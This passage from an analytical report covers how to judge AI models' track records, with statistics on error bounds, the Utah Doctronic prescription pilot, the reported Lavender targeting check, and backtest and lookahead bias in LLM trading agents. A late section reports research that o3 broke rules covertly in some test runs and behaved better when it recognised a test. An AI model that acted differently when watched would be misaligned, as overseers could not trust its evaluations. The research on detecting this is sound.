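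The test needs some adjustment for a network, though regularity matters just as much because a network can only learn patterns that existed in its training data. Slow feedback is less of an obstacle to learning, because a bank can wait five years for its loans to mature and then train on all of them at once. But the bank still needs prompt feedback to notice when a pattern has stopped holding. Kahneman and Klein also accepted that where regularities are weak, a formula can beat people because it applies the weak cues consistently, so failing their test is not a reason to return to intuition.

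| Field | Use | How regular is the environment? | How soon does the right answer arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Card fraud | Partly: criminals change their methods | Days or weeks, when customers dispute payments |
| Finance | Lending | Fairly, until a recession or a change in the rules | Months or years; never for people the bank refuses |
| Finance | Trading | Weakly: patterns fade as other traders use them | Seconds to days |
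| Medicine | Reading scans | Mostly, though scanners and patients differ between hospitals | Days after a biopsy; years, or never, for a scan that looked clear |
| Medicine | Watching premature babies | Mostly | Hours or days |
| Military | Marking objects in images | Partly: vehicles keep their shape, but weather changes and enemies hide | Sometimes after a strike; rarely for objects the software missed |
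| Military | Proposing plans | Weakly: the enemy reacts, and wars differ | Late and unclear; never for the plans a commander rejects |

The entries are rough judgements, and the differences within a field are as large as those between fields. Traders get excellent feedback, but markets have very little regularity, so a strategy with a fine record can stop working overnight. Lenders get slow feedback, but they have readable models that nearly match the opaque ones, so they have the weakest case for using an opaque one. No readable model competes with the opaque ones on medical scans, but disease changes slowly and hospitals can run trials, which makes London's approach most convincing there.

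Military planning does badly on every criterion. The environment is irregular, feedback is poor, and the language models that now help draft plans have no readable substitute. Exercises provide feedback, and the US Army has used them for this with Maven, but they are more regular than war, partly because no real enemy is trying to disrupt them.

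## Counting how many errors a track record rules out

An institution that gets feedback can compare its model's past outputs with what turned out to be correct. The most reassuring result is a long run without a mistake, but how reassuring it should be depends on the number of cases. Strong reassurance usually takes more cases than people expect.

### What a clean record shows

If a model fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it gets *n* cases right in a row is (1 − p)^n. A model that fails once in 50 cases has a 13% chance of getting through 100 cases without a failure, so 100 clean cases don't rule out that failure rate. Its chance of getting through 250 is 0.6%, so 250 clean cases are strong evidence that the model fails less often than once in 50.

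Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest rate not ruled out is called the 95% upper bound, and solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives its value, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, so for more than about 30 cases the bound is close to 3/n.

| Clean cases in a row | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|
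| 10 | above 26% |
| 100 | above 3% |
| 250 | above 1.2% |
| 1,000 | above 0.3% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% |
| 30,000 | above 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A hospital whose model has handled 250 cases without a failure can therefore say that the model probably fails less than about once in 84 cases, but not that it fails less than once in 1,000. If one failure turns up in n cases, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 cases instead of the 30,000 needed with no failures.

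The 95% means that if the true error rate were above the bound, a run this clean would happen less than one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the various rates were before the test.

The formula assumes that every case has the same chance of failure and that cases are independent, so the result of one gives no information about the next. Real cases often come in clusters. Suppose 250 prescription renewals come from 100 patients, and the model gets either all or none of each patient's renewals right. The test then contains only 100 independent cases, and the bound rises from 1.2% to 3%. The bound also applies only to cases like those in the test, and it is invalid if somebody chose the model from many because it made no errors in the test.

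### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing software, made by the company Doctronic, that renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The program then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

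The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages of review. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

| Stage | What physicians review | Failure rates that a clean stage would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| One: the first 250 patients | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Above 1.2% |
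| Two: the next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards | Above 0.3%, or 0.24% together with stage one |
| Three: everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number of renewals |

Press accounts differ on the later stages. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, then a random 10% after that. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so Nolan's version would mean at least 2,250 reviewed renewals. Under the agreement, by contrast, the first 250 patients are spread over about 190 drugs, which is little more than one patient per drug.

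Doctronic's founders told Nolan that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. Even if stages one and two went perfectly, a failure rate of 0.24% would be possible. At that rate, 20,000 patients with one renewal each would get 48 bad renewals. The third stage is good at catching common errors but slow to catch rare ones. If the program handled 10,000 renewals a month and one each month was dangerous, reviewers reading 5–10% of them would come across a dangerous one about every 10 to 20 months.

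### The first results

In May 2026 the state published figures for the first five months. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, in the other 9% the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two physicians thought the renewal was appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. The program escalated the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, who judged the escalation appropriate in 69% and overcautious in 31%.

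Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the number of cases behind these percentages. The pilot was still in stage one, so under the agreement the percentages cover at most 250 patients, although some patients renewed more than one drug. If there were 250 requests, the program would have recommended 180 renewals, the first physician would have agreed with 164, and no physician would have supported five of them. Five out of 180 is consistent with a true rate of unsupported recommendations from about 1% to 6%.

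The 97% agreement rate is also biased in the program's favor, because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. A second opinion could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. If a second physician had also read the renewals that the first approved and questioned one in twenty of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of the program's recommendations.

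The state's comparison is fairer. Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the program as often as they agreed with each other. Physicians differ over renewals, so nobody should expect 100% agreement.

Doctronic also says that its system matches clinicians 99.2% of the time. That figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The agreement cites the study, and the company's founders are among its listed authors. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in all but four consultations, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Treating a new complaint is a different task from renewing an old prescription, so the study provides little evidence about the pilot.

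### Agreement with physicians and harm to patients

Even a high rate of agreement is weaker evidence than patients' outcomes. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the program had gathered. If it failed to ask about dizziness, both the program and the physician would miss that the patient had been fainting, and the case would count as agreement. Physicians also make mistakes, and someone who sees a recommendation first may go along with it. These physicians were also reviewing their own company's product.

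Disagreement is an imperfect measure too, because a physician who asks for another blood test may be overcautious. Someone has to follow the patient to find out whether a renewal did harm.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status note written about three months into the pilot, records no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". But in stage one a physician approves every prescription before a patient can have it, so the lack of incidents is evidence about the program and the physician together. Only the disagreements show what the program would have done alone.

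The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) promised to track safety outcomes and whether patients kept taking their medicine. The status note leaves most outcome measures to later stages. Doctronic must report any harm to a patient "of which Participant becomes aware", which could miss a patient who goes to hospital and never tells the company. Judging the outcomes would also require a comparison group, because people with heart disease and diabetes fall ill whoever renews their prescriptions.

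Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (March 2026) criticised the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation. According to Fierce Healthcare, the state has since started one, which the slides describe as a check of the company's reported data. Until its results appear, the public agreement figures depend on the judgement of Doctronic's physicians.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). The physician's review is a good reason to think patients are safe in stage one, but it has no bearing on whether the program is ready for stage two.

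Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in stage one after seven months. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, still counted it among the state's pilots on 9 October. The pilot's twelve-month term began on 24 October 2025, so it could continue past late October 2026 only if the state granted the one extension the agreement allows.

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three pilots the state has added, including a second refill service, August AI, which also starts with human review before the refill reaches the patient. In November the state published a draft law on clinical AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific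 individual" before it reaches the patient. Only the first of Doctronic's three stages would meet that definition in every case.

### Weighing errors by harm

Doctronic's list includes melatonin, which people take to sleep, and apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. A bad renewal of either counts as one error, but the consequences are very different.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two programs and scores a wasted trip to the pharmacy as 1 unit of harm and a major bleed as 1,000. The programs would do as follows over 10,000 renewals.

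| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 100 | 10 |
| Severe errors | 0 | 1 |
| Renewals handled correctly | 99.00% | 99.89% |
| Total harm | 100 | 1,010 |
| Chance of a clean run of 250 cases | 8% | 76% |

Program B is more accurate but does ten times as much harm. A hospital that tested both programs on 250 cases and kept the one with fewer errors would almost certainly keep B, because the test has only a 2.5% chance of including a severe error. The weight of 1,000 is a judgement, and another hospital might choose 50, which would make B the better program.

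It is better to set a separate limit for each kind of error. Showing that minor errors occur in fewer than 5% of cases takes only 59 cases without one, but showing that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000, unless the hospital can test for them directly. For example, if pharmacists know that one request in 100 involves a dangerous combination of drugs, they could put together 300 such requests and see whether the program refuses them all. If it does, it probably misses fewer than 1% of them, which is fewer than 1 in 10,000 of all requests. This takes 300 cases instead of 30,000, but it covers only dangers that the pharmacists thought of and whose frequency they know.

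### Why testing can't show that failures are extremely rare

For some uses even 1 in 10,000 is far too high. Engineers of civil aircraft aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could show that software meets such a standard. By the rule above, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years.

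Butler and Finelli also considered a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system acts on the majority's answer. If each version failed once in 1,000 cases and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together only once in a million. But programmers working apart tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. That joint failure rate can be confirmed only by counting failures over three million cases, which is the kind of testing the shortcut was meant to avoid. The same objection applies to a bank that approves a loan only when two networks agree, since both have probably learned from the same kind of records.

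Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, specialists in software reliability, reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no view about a program's failure rate and sees it run for a thousand hours without failing should give it only about a 50% chance of running for another thousand. If the record counts separate cases instead of hours, someone who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely should put the chance of *m* more error-free cases after *n* at (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 250 error-free renewals, the chance that the next 250 are also error-free is about 50%, and the chance for the next 10,000 is about 2%.

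Littlewood and Strigini argued that a test can leave a person confident in extreme reliability only if that person was nearly confident already, on other grounds. They considered grounds such as good development practice and experience with similar programs, and found none strong enough for the highest reliability standards.

These papers were about software that engineers had written and could inspect, which isn't true of a neural network. But the papers' conclusion applies only to very low failure rates. A lender that can tolerate one wrong forecast in ten can test for that error rate on a few hundred loans. A card company gets prompt feedback on millions of payments, so it can measure quite rare errors. The problem is worst where severe errors are rare and few cases have known answers.

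### Adding evidence from before the test

If testing alone isn't enough, an assessor can combine it with other evidence, but it is easy to overestimate what that evidence shows. In 2011, Peter Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues proposed a cautious method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, which later researchers call conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the other evidence supports and assumes the worst case consistent with it for everything else.

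Suppose an assessor wants to be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in 10,000 cases. From the way the supplier built it, she is already 90% confident that it fails at most once in 100,000. If she is wrong about that, she has no idea what the rate is. Under the method, she then assumes it is just above 1 in 10,000, because that is the unacceptable rate most likely to produce a test with no failures.

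Her odds that the program is good start at 9 to 1, and she needs 19 to 1. Each clean case is slightly more likely from a good program than from a bad one, so it multiplies her odds by about 1.00009. She needs about 8,300 clean cases to reach 19 to 1, compared with 30,000 for someone relying on the test alone. With 250 clean cases, her confidence rises from 90% to 90.2%.

If she had started at 50%, she would have needed about 32,700 clean cases, slightly more than the test alone requires. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of confidence differ slightly, but under this method weak prior evidence does not reduce the number of cases needed.

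Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues later applied the method to self-driving cars, whose makers also can't drive enough miles to show by testing alone that fatal crashes are rare enough. For a neural network, it is hard to justify the initial 90%. Developers can offer the evidence that reliabilists ask for, such as robustness tests and the history of similar networks, but they have no short program that someone has checked line by line, and Duede's objection to that history also applies here. Two careful assessors could reasonably start at 90% and 50%, and the method can't settle which of them is right. It does require them to state the number, so a regulator can ask where it came from.

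### The reported check of Lavender

Checking a few hundred outputs can show that errors are common, but the sample is too small to show that they are rare. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site *Local Call* that Israel's army had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed intelligence officers, said that intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred outputs by hand and found the program about 90% accurate on whether a person belonged to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of its lists. At its peak, Lavender had marked about 37,000 people.

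The army disputes this, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently.

The report gives no exact sample size. If staff checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, the true error rate was probably between 7% and 14%. That would mean about 2,600 to 5,100 errors among the 37,000 names, with 3,700 as the central estimate. Checking 500 names and finding the same 10% error rate would narrow the range only to between 2,800 and 4,800. If the officers' account is right, the army didn't need a larger sample to know that thousands of people were wrongly listed.

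The calculation assumes that the 37,000 names resembled the sample. One officer told Abraham that the total kept changing, depending on where the army set the bar for counting someone as a Hamas operative. A lower bar adds people about whom the evidence is weaker, so a check made with a higher bar may understate the errors made with a lower one. The staff who checked the sample also relied on intelligence to decide who belonged to Hamas, and that intelligence may have been wrong in the same way as the program's data.

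If the army's account is right, the 37,000 names were never a list of people to attack, and the 10% is the share of wrong entries in a database that analysts still had to check. If the officers' account is right, the 10% understates the harm because it counts only the people wrongly marked, not anyone killed beside them. Either way, an outsider would need the error rate of analysts working without the program to judge whether it made targeting better or worse, and the army has not published one.

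## Checking a record for selection, leaked answers and missing outcomes

The error bounds in the previous section assume that the tested cases are a fair sample of the model's work. Even a long enough record can mislead if somebody picked it from many records, if the model's training data contained the answers, or if the worst cases have no known outcome. Trading shows the first two problems most clearly, because profits are easy to measure and sellers have a motive to inflate them.

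### How many years of profit it takes to show skill

Investors usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio. This is its average yearly return above the risk-free rate (what government bills pay), divided by its volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly returns). A strategy that beats government bills by 8% a year on average, with a volatility of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

Over *y* years, the average return has a standard error of the volatility divided by √y. The t-statistic is the number of standard errors between the average and zero, so:

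t = average excess return ÷ (volatility ÷ √y) = Sharpe ratio × √y

By convention, a result is considered distinguishable from luck when t reaches about 1.96. A measured ratio of 0.5 therefore needs a record of (1.96 ÷ 0.5)², or about 15 years. A strategy whose true ratio is 0.5 has only an even chance of passing with a record that long, because luck pushes its measured ratio below 0.5 half the time. For an 80% chance, it needs about 31 years. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) puts the requirement at 43 years for 99.9% confidence.

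These figures assume that returns follow a bell curve. Many strategies instead make small, steady gains and occasionally lose a lot, as an insurer does, and their ratios look best just before the loss. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, corrected for this with a minimum track record length. The number of periods needed to show that the true ratio is above zero is:

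1 + [1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²] × (1.645 ÷ SR)²

SR is the measured ratio per period. Skewness is negative when big losses outweigh big gains, and kurtosis is higher when extreme returns are common (a bell curve has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3). The formula uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 because it tests only whether the strategy's true ratio is above zero. That is why *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) gives 10.8 years for a ratio of 0.5.

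He also gives the example of a fund with two years of monthly returns and a yearly ratio of 1.59, which looks excellent. Its returns have a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2. If they had followed a bell curve, 15 months would have been enough to show skill, but the formula requires about 35 months for these returns, so the two-year record is too short.

### The best of 100 worthless strategies

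Suppose a researcher tries 100 strategies on one year of past prices, and none has any skill. Each has a true ratio of zero, but the measured ratios scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for the best ratio to expect among N such strategies:

(1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))

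Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For N = 100 the formula gives 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5. For a test on y years of prices, this figure is divided by √y, so a longer test reduces it.

| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best ratio over one year | Expected best ratio over five years |
|---|---|---|
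| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 45 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

An investor who sees only the best of the 100 strategies, with its t-statistic of 2.5, concludes that it works, although its expected Sharpe ratio next year is zero.

The minimum track record length doesn't help here, because it treats the strategy as the only one anybody tried. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) warns against confusing it with the minimum backtest length, which does allow for the number of trials. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for both the number of trials and the shape of the returns. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) sets out the calculation:

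DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR₀ is the ratio we would expect from the best of N worthless strategies, T is the number of returns, and Φ converts the result into a probability. This is the chance that a strategy whose true ratio was only SR₀ would have done worse than this one. If a strategy shows a ratio of 3 over a year of daily bell-curve returns and was the only one tried, the probability is about 99.9%. If it was the best of 100, the probability falls to about 67%, too low for most analysts to accept.

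*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* applies the test to its own strategies. With 545 trials in its log and 139 days of test data, a strategy had to beat a ratio of 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year. None came close. The log later grew to 1,620 trials, which by the same formula raises the hurdle only to about 0.29 a day. Because the hurdle rises so slowly, an investor who knows only roughly how many strategies somebody tried can still make a useful correction.

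Deciding what counts as a trial is harder. Twelve versions of a prompt that produce almost identical trades are closer to one trial than to twelve. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a system that records every strategy a language model proposes, so nobody has to reconstruct the count from memory.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies of trading systems built on large language models (LLMs). Selection was a relevant concern in 16 of them, and the reviewers found no correction for the number of trials in any of these. The developers of one system, FinMem, chose its risk setting by looking at which one earned the most during the test. They also ran the system five times, but repeating a test doesn't correct for having picked the winning setting. The review covered a hand-picked set of studies, so it doesn't show how common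 the problem is in the field.

The choice of cases can bias a record as much as the choice of strategy. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested agents on 56 large US companies. Buying equal amounts of all 56 would have earned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500 index. The 56 are large companies today partly because their shares did well after 2020.

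Hospitals and armies also choose among models. Suppose a hospital tests 20 models on 100 cases, and each model fails on average once in 50 cases. Each has a 13% chance of finishing the test without a failure, as the previous section showed. If the models fail independently, the chance that at least one finishes without a failure is about 94%, and the hospital will probably buy a model that did.

### When the training text contains the answers

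A language model learns from text written up to a certain date, its training cutoff. If a bank tests the model on share prices from before that date, the training text may include newspaper reports of what happened next, so the model could give the right answer without any skill at forecasting.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, tested for this bias in Llama-3.3-70B, which has a training cutoff of December 2023. They gave the model a company's name, ticker symbol and a date, with no news, and asked whether the shares rose or fell that day, allowing "unknown" as an answer. Kodak's shares rose by as much as 318% on 29 July 2020, after the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. For that date, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Across all companies, the probability of answering "up" or "down" fell to almost zero for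 dates after the cutoff.

They then checked whether this recall had improved the model's forecasts. For dates before the cutoff, a one-step improvement in the model's reading of a headline (from neutral to positive, for example) was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. That figure grew by about a third when recall was one standard deviation stronger. In 2024, after the cutoff, recall made no measurable difference. Some of the forecasting power in the earlier years therefore came from memory, though the test doesn't show that all of it did.

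A simpler method compares a trading system's profits before and after the model's training cutoff. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose cutoff was October 2023. They compared two half-years in which the market rose by almost the same amount, 13.79% in 2021 and 13.35% in 2024. All five agents did much worse in the later period, with Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower and total returns 50% to 72% lower.

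Xu and colleagues point out that a drop like this can't by itself prove memorisation, because the market changed as well. Matching the overall rise still leaves other differences between the periods, such as which companies did well. When Li and colleagues altered the news, prices and other data given to the agents, between 69% and 82% of the forecasts stayed the same, as one would expect if the agents were relying on memory. But a forecast can also stay the same because the change doesn't matter.

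Newer results show the same pattern, with smaller differences. *MemTrial* (2026) had language models divide money among asset classes. Compared with an equal split, gpt-4.1-mini earned 0.13 percentage points a month more before its training cutoff and 0.10 points less afterwards. Hiding the dates didn't remove the earlier advantage. Either the model could still recognise the period from other clues, or those years were easier for reasons unrelated to memory. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 0 means no better than random and 1 means a perfect ranking. After the cutoff the correlation was 0.25, which could be luck because there were so few cases.

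Testing a model only on data from after its training cutoff removes the leak, but for a recent model it leaves just a few months of data. Masking company names helps only partly. Developers can also train a new model on text up to a chosen year, as in *DatedGPT* (2026), but this is expensive, and a good result for that model is weak evidence about the much larger one a bank would buy. Hospitals have the same problem if they test a language model on published case reports, since the diagnosis may be in the training text.

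A test can also leak the answers when the model hasn't memorized them. Wang tested a rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. The rule made 0.32% a trade when each headline was matched to that day's closing price. But 178 of the headlines came out after the market had closed, so nobody could have traded on them at that price. When the rule traded at the next morning's opening price instead, it lost 0.07% a trade.

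### Live trading tests

Answers can't leak into a live test, because the outcomes don't exist yet when the model makes its decisions. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) gives language models streaming market data and has them manage a simulated portfolio. Models' scores on conventional tests were a poor guide to how well they traded. The test lasted 50 days and, according to Xu and colleagues, left out fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes the Agent Market Arena, which ran four agent designs on five language models. The agents traded the shares of two companies and two cryptocurrencies daily, and had been running for two months at publication. A third live test, DeepFund, covered March and April 2025 and was later extended. It also left out fees.

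These tests were too short to show skill, whatever the agents earned. Fifty trading days is a fifth of a year, so the standard error of the yearly Sharpe ratio is about 2.2, and an agent would need a ratio of about 4.4 to be two standard errors above zero. The highest ratio in López de Prado's table of hedge-fund indices is 2.3. A live test can be extended only by waiting, and it can't be repeated on the same days with a newer model.

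The most informative recent evidence comes from Wang's replay of past markets, which ran six models 91 times over a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022 and the crash and recovery of 2020. Each headline appeared only after its publication time. In runs that hid company names and dates, the models' average returns in the 2026 period ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while the S&P 500 fund earned 12.1% and a simple rule that followed price trends earned 19.0%. The three models with training cutoffs before that period began earned −0.6%, 6.3% and 7.2%.

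Wang also split each run's return into the part earned by holding the market, or a style of share such as fast-growing companies, and the part earned by picking particular shares. In the median run, the market and style holdings accounted for 78% of the return. None of the 91 runs showed significant skill at picking shares, which returned an average of −2.3% a year. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) found much the same with company identities masked. Its best model earned almost nothing from picking shares, and the others lost money doing so.

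In 2022 all six of Wang's models lost less than the market, but they had mostly kept a large part of their money in cash. The smaller losses don't necessarily show good judgement, because a bank can get the same protection by holding cash without the model.

Two runs of the same model that differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. A ranking based on a single run of each model therefore largely reflects luck. The six models were small to mid-size. The largest models might do better, but nobody selling one has a live record long enough to show it.

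### Refused applicants and treated patients

A lender learns whether a loan goes bad only if it makes the loan. The usual name for this problem is selective labels, as in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020). The network's record therefore includes defaults by people it wrongly approved, but not its mistakes in refusing people who would have repaid. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Moreira-Matias and Papakonstantinou, 2019) describes a second effect, that a model trained only on accepted borrowers does worse on the full range of applicants because its training data excludes the rejected ones.

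Lenders often guess how refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) uses a simple model to label some refused applicants as likely good or bad borrowers. It adds more bad borrowers than good ones to the training data, assuming that the score that refused them was better than chance. That assumption is reasonable for training, but a lender checking whether its old score was unfair to these applicants can't start by assuming that the score was mostly right.

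*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) treats the refused applicants as missing data and discusses reweighting and extrapolation. Reweighting gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the refused ones. But a lender that refuses everyone with a forecast above 40% has no accepted borrowers above that line to reweight. Extrapolation assumes that the pattern below the line continues above it, which the lender can't check.

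The best remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants whom the network would refuse. The choice has to be random because loan officers would pick the people they already had reasons to trust. Suppose the network would refuse 2,000 people a year, with an average forecast default rate of 50%, and the lender approves 100 of them at random. If 30 default, the true rate among all 2,000 is probably between 21% and 40%, so the network's forecasts were too high. At a loss of £3,000 each, the defaults cost £90,000, less the interest from the 70 who repaid. When the lender recalculates the network's error rate, it counts each of the 100 as 20 applicants.

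*Profitable Bandits* (2018) describes this as a trade-off between using what the lender knows and paying to learn more. Borrowers can be harmed too, since a default can damage their finances for years. A lender can limit the harm by keeping the random loans small and excluding applicants with the highest forecast risk of default, though it then learns nothing about those applicants.

In medicine, treatment hides what would have happened without it. Suppose an alarm flags 100 patients as likely to collapse within a day, and 60 of them would have done so. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 45 of the collapses. The record shows 15 collapses, so the alarm appears to have been wrong 85 times when it was actually wrong 40 times. Similarly, intensive care made the asthma patients look low-risk. Missing outcomes can also make a model look better than it is. If software marks a scan as clear, nobody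 orders a biopsy, and a missed cancer counts as a correct answer until the patient has symptoms.

Hospitals can have a second radiologist read a random sample of the scans that the software cleared, which takes time but puts no patient at risk. A trial could hide the alarm from doctors for a random half of patients, but this is acceptable only while doctors have real doubts about whether the alarm helps.

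### People killed in strikes

An army that strikes a building may never learn who was inside. If analysts record the dead as militants because the targeting software had listed them as militants, the software will look accurate whether or not it was. The record will also omit militants the software missed, unless they are later linked to an attack.

Random approval has no lawful military equivalent, because an army can't strike people it believes are civilians to test its software. An army can instead have a separate team check a random sample of proposed targets before any strike, using sources the software didn't have. It can also add people whom independent evidence shows to be civilians to the software's input and count how many it marks as targets. After a strike, the army can compare its own list of the dead with names from families, hospitals and journalists. All of these checks take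 time, and the independent sources may be poorest where the fighting is heaviest.

### Models that behave differently in a test

A language model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that a new kind of training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. They also found that recognising a test made the model less likely to break rules covertly, so they could not rule out that this recognition caused part of the drop.

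*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models with public weights. In all six, a simple classifier could use that activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUC above 0.7. But such internal differences don't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that models which mention being tested behave only slightly differently as a result. It also cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied at noticeably different rates when they appeared to be under observation.

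The evidence is too mixed for a bank to say how much its own test results are inflated. The bank can make the test resemble real work by running past cases through the software its staff use, then check whether error rates in daily use match those in the test. If they don't, the network may have recognized the test, but there are other possible causes, such as changes in the cases.

### Questions to ask of any record

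The supplier should be able to show a log of every model it tried, including the failures. If it has no log, the buyer can assume a number. For a trading strategy with a one-year record, assuming 1,000 trials instead of 100 raises the best Sharpe ratio expected by luck alone only from 2.5 to 3.3, so even a pessimistic guess won't rule out a really good strategy with a long record.

**Who chose the period and the cases, and when?** Ideally, the buyer chose them before anyone saw the results, and they come after the model's training cutoff. Xu and colleagues found that one trading study, CryptoTrade, justified its choice of cryptocurrencies by their market values in June 2024, although its main tests covered 2023. The developers may have chosen with hindsight, though this doesn't prove it.

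The supplier should report how many cases have no known outcome, as well as the error rate for the rest. Suppose a model has handled 1,000 cases, the outcome is known for 900, and the model was wrong in 18 of those. The supplier can truthfully advertise a 2% error rate. The rate over all 1,000 cases is 1.8% if the model was right in all 100 missing cases, and 11.8% if it was wrong in all of them. A buyer who can't accept an 11.8% error rate needs to find out what happened in some of the missing cases, starting with a random sample.

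## Testing whether the record holds in a new place or time

Even a long, fairly chosen record with no missing outcomes describes only the cases it came from. A hospital that buys a model will use it on its own future patients, who may differ from those in the supplier's test. Researchers call such a difference distribution shift, and they usually look for it through external validation, which means testing the model on cases from another institution. Results can get much worse in a new place even when the model works as well as before.

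### How a rarer illness spoils an alarm

Suppose an alarm goes off for 80% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of the others (its specificity). Its developer tested it on a ward where one patient in ten had the illness. A hospital then installs it on all its wards, where one patient in a hundred has it.

| Per 1,000 patients | One in ten ill | One in a hundred ill |
|---|---|---|
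| Ill patients | 100 | 10 |
| True alarms | 80 | 8 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 47% | 7% |

The share of cases that have the condition is called the base rate. For any base rate *b*:

share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × b) ÷ [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)]

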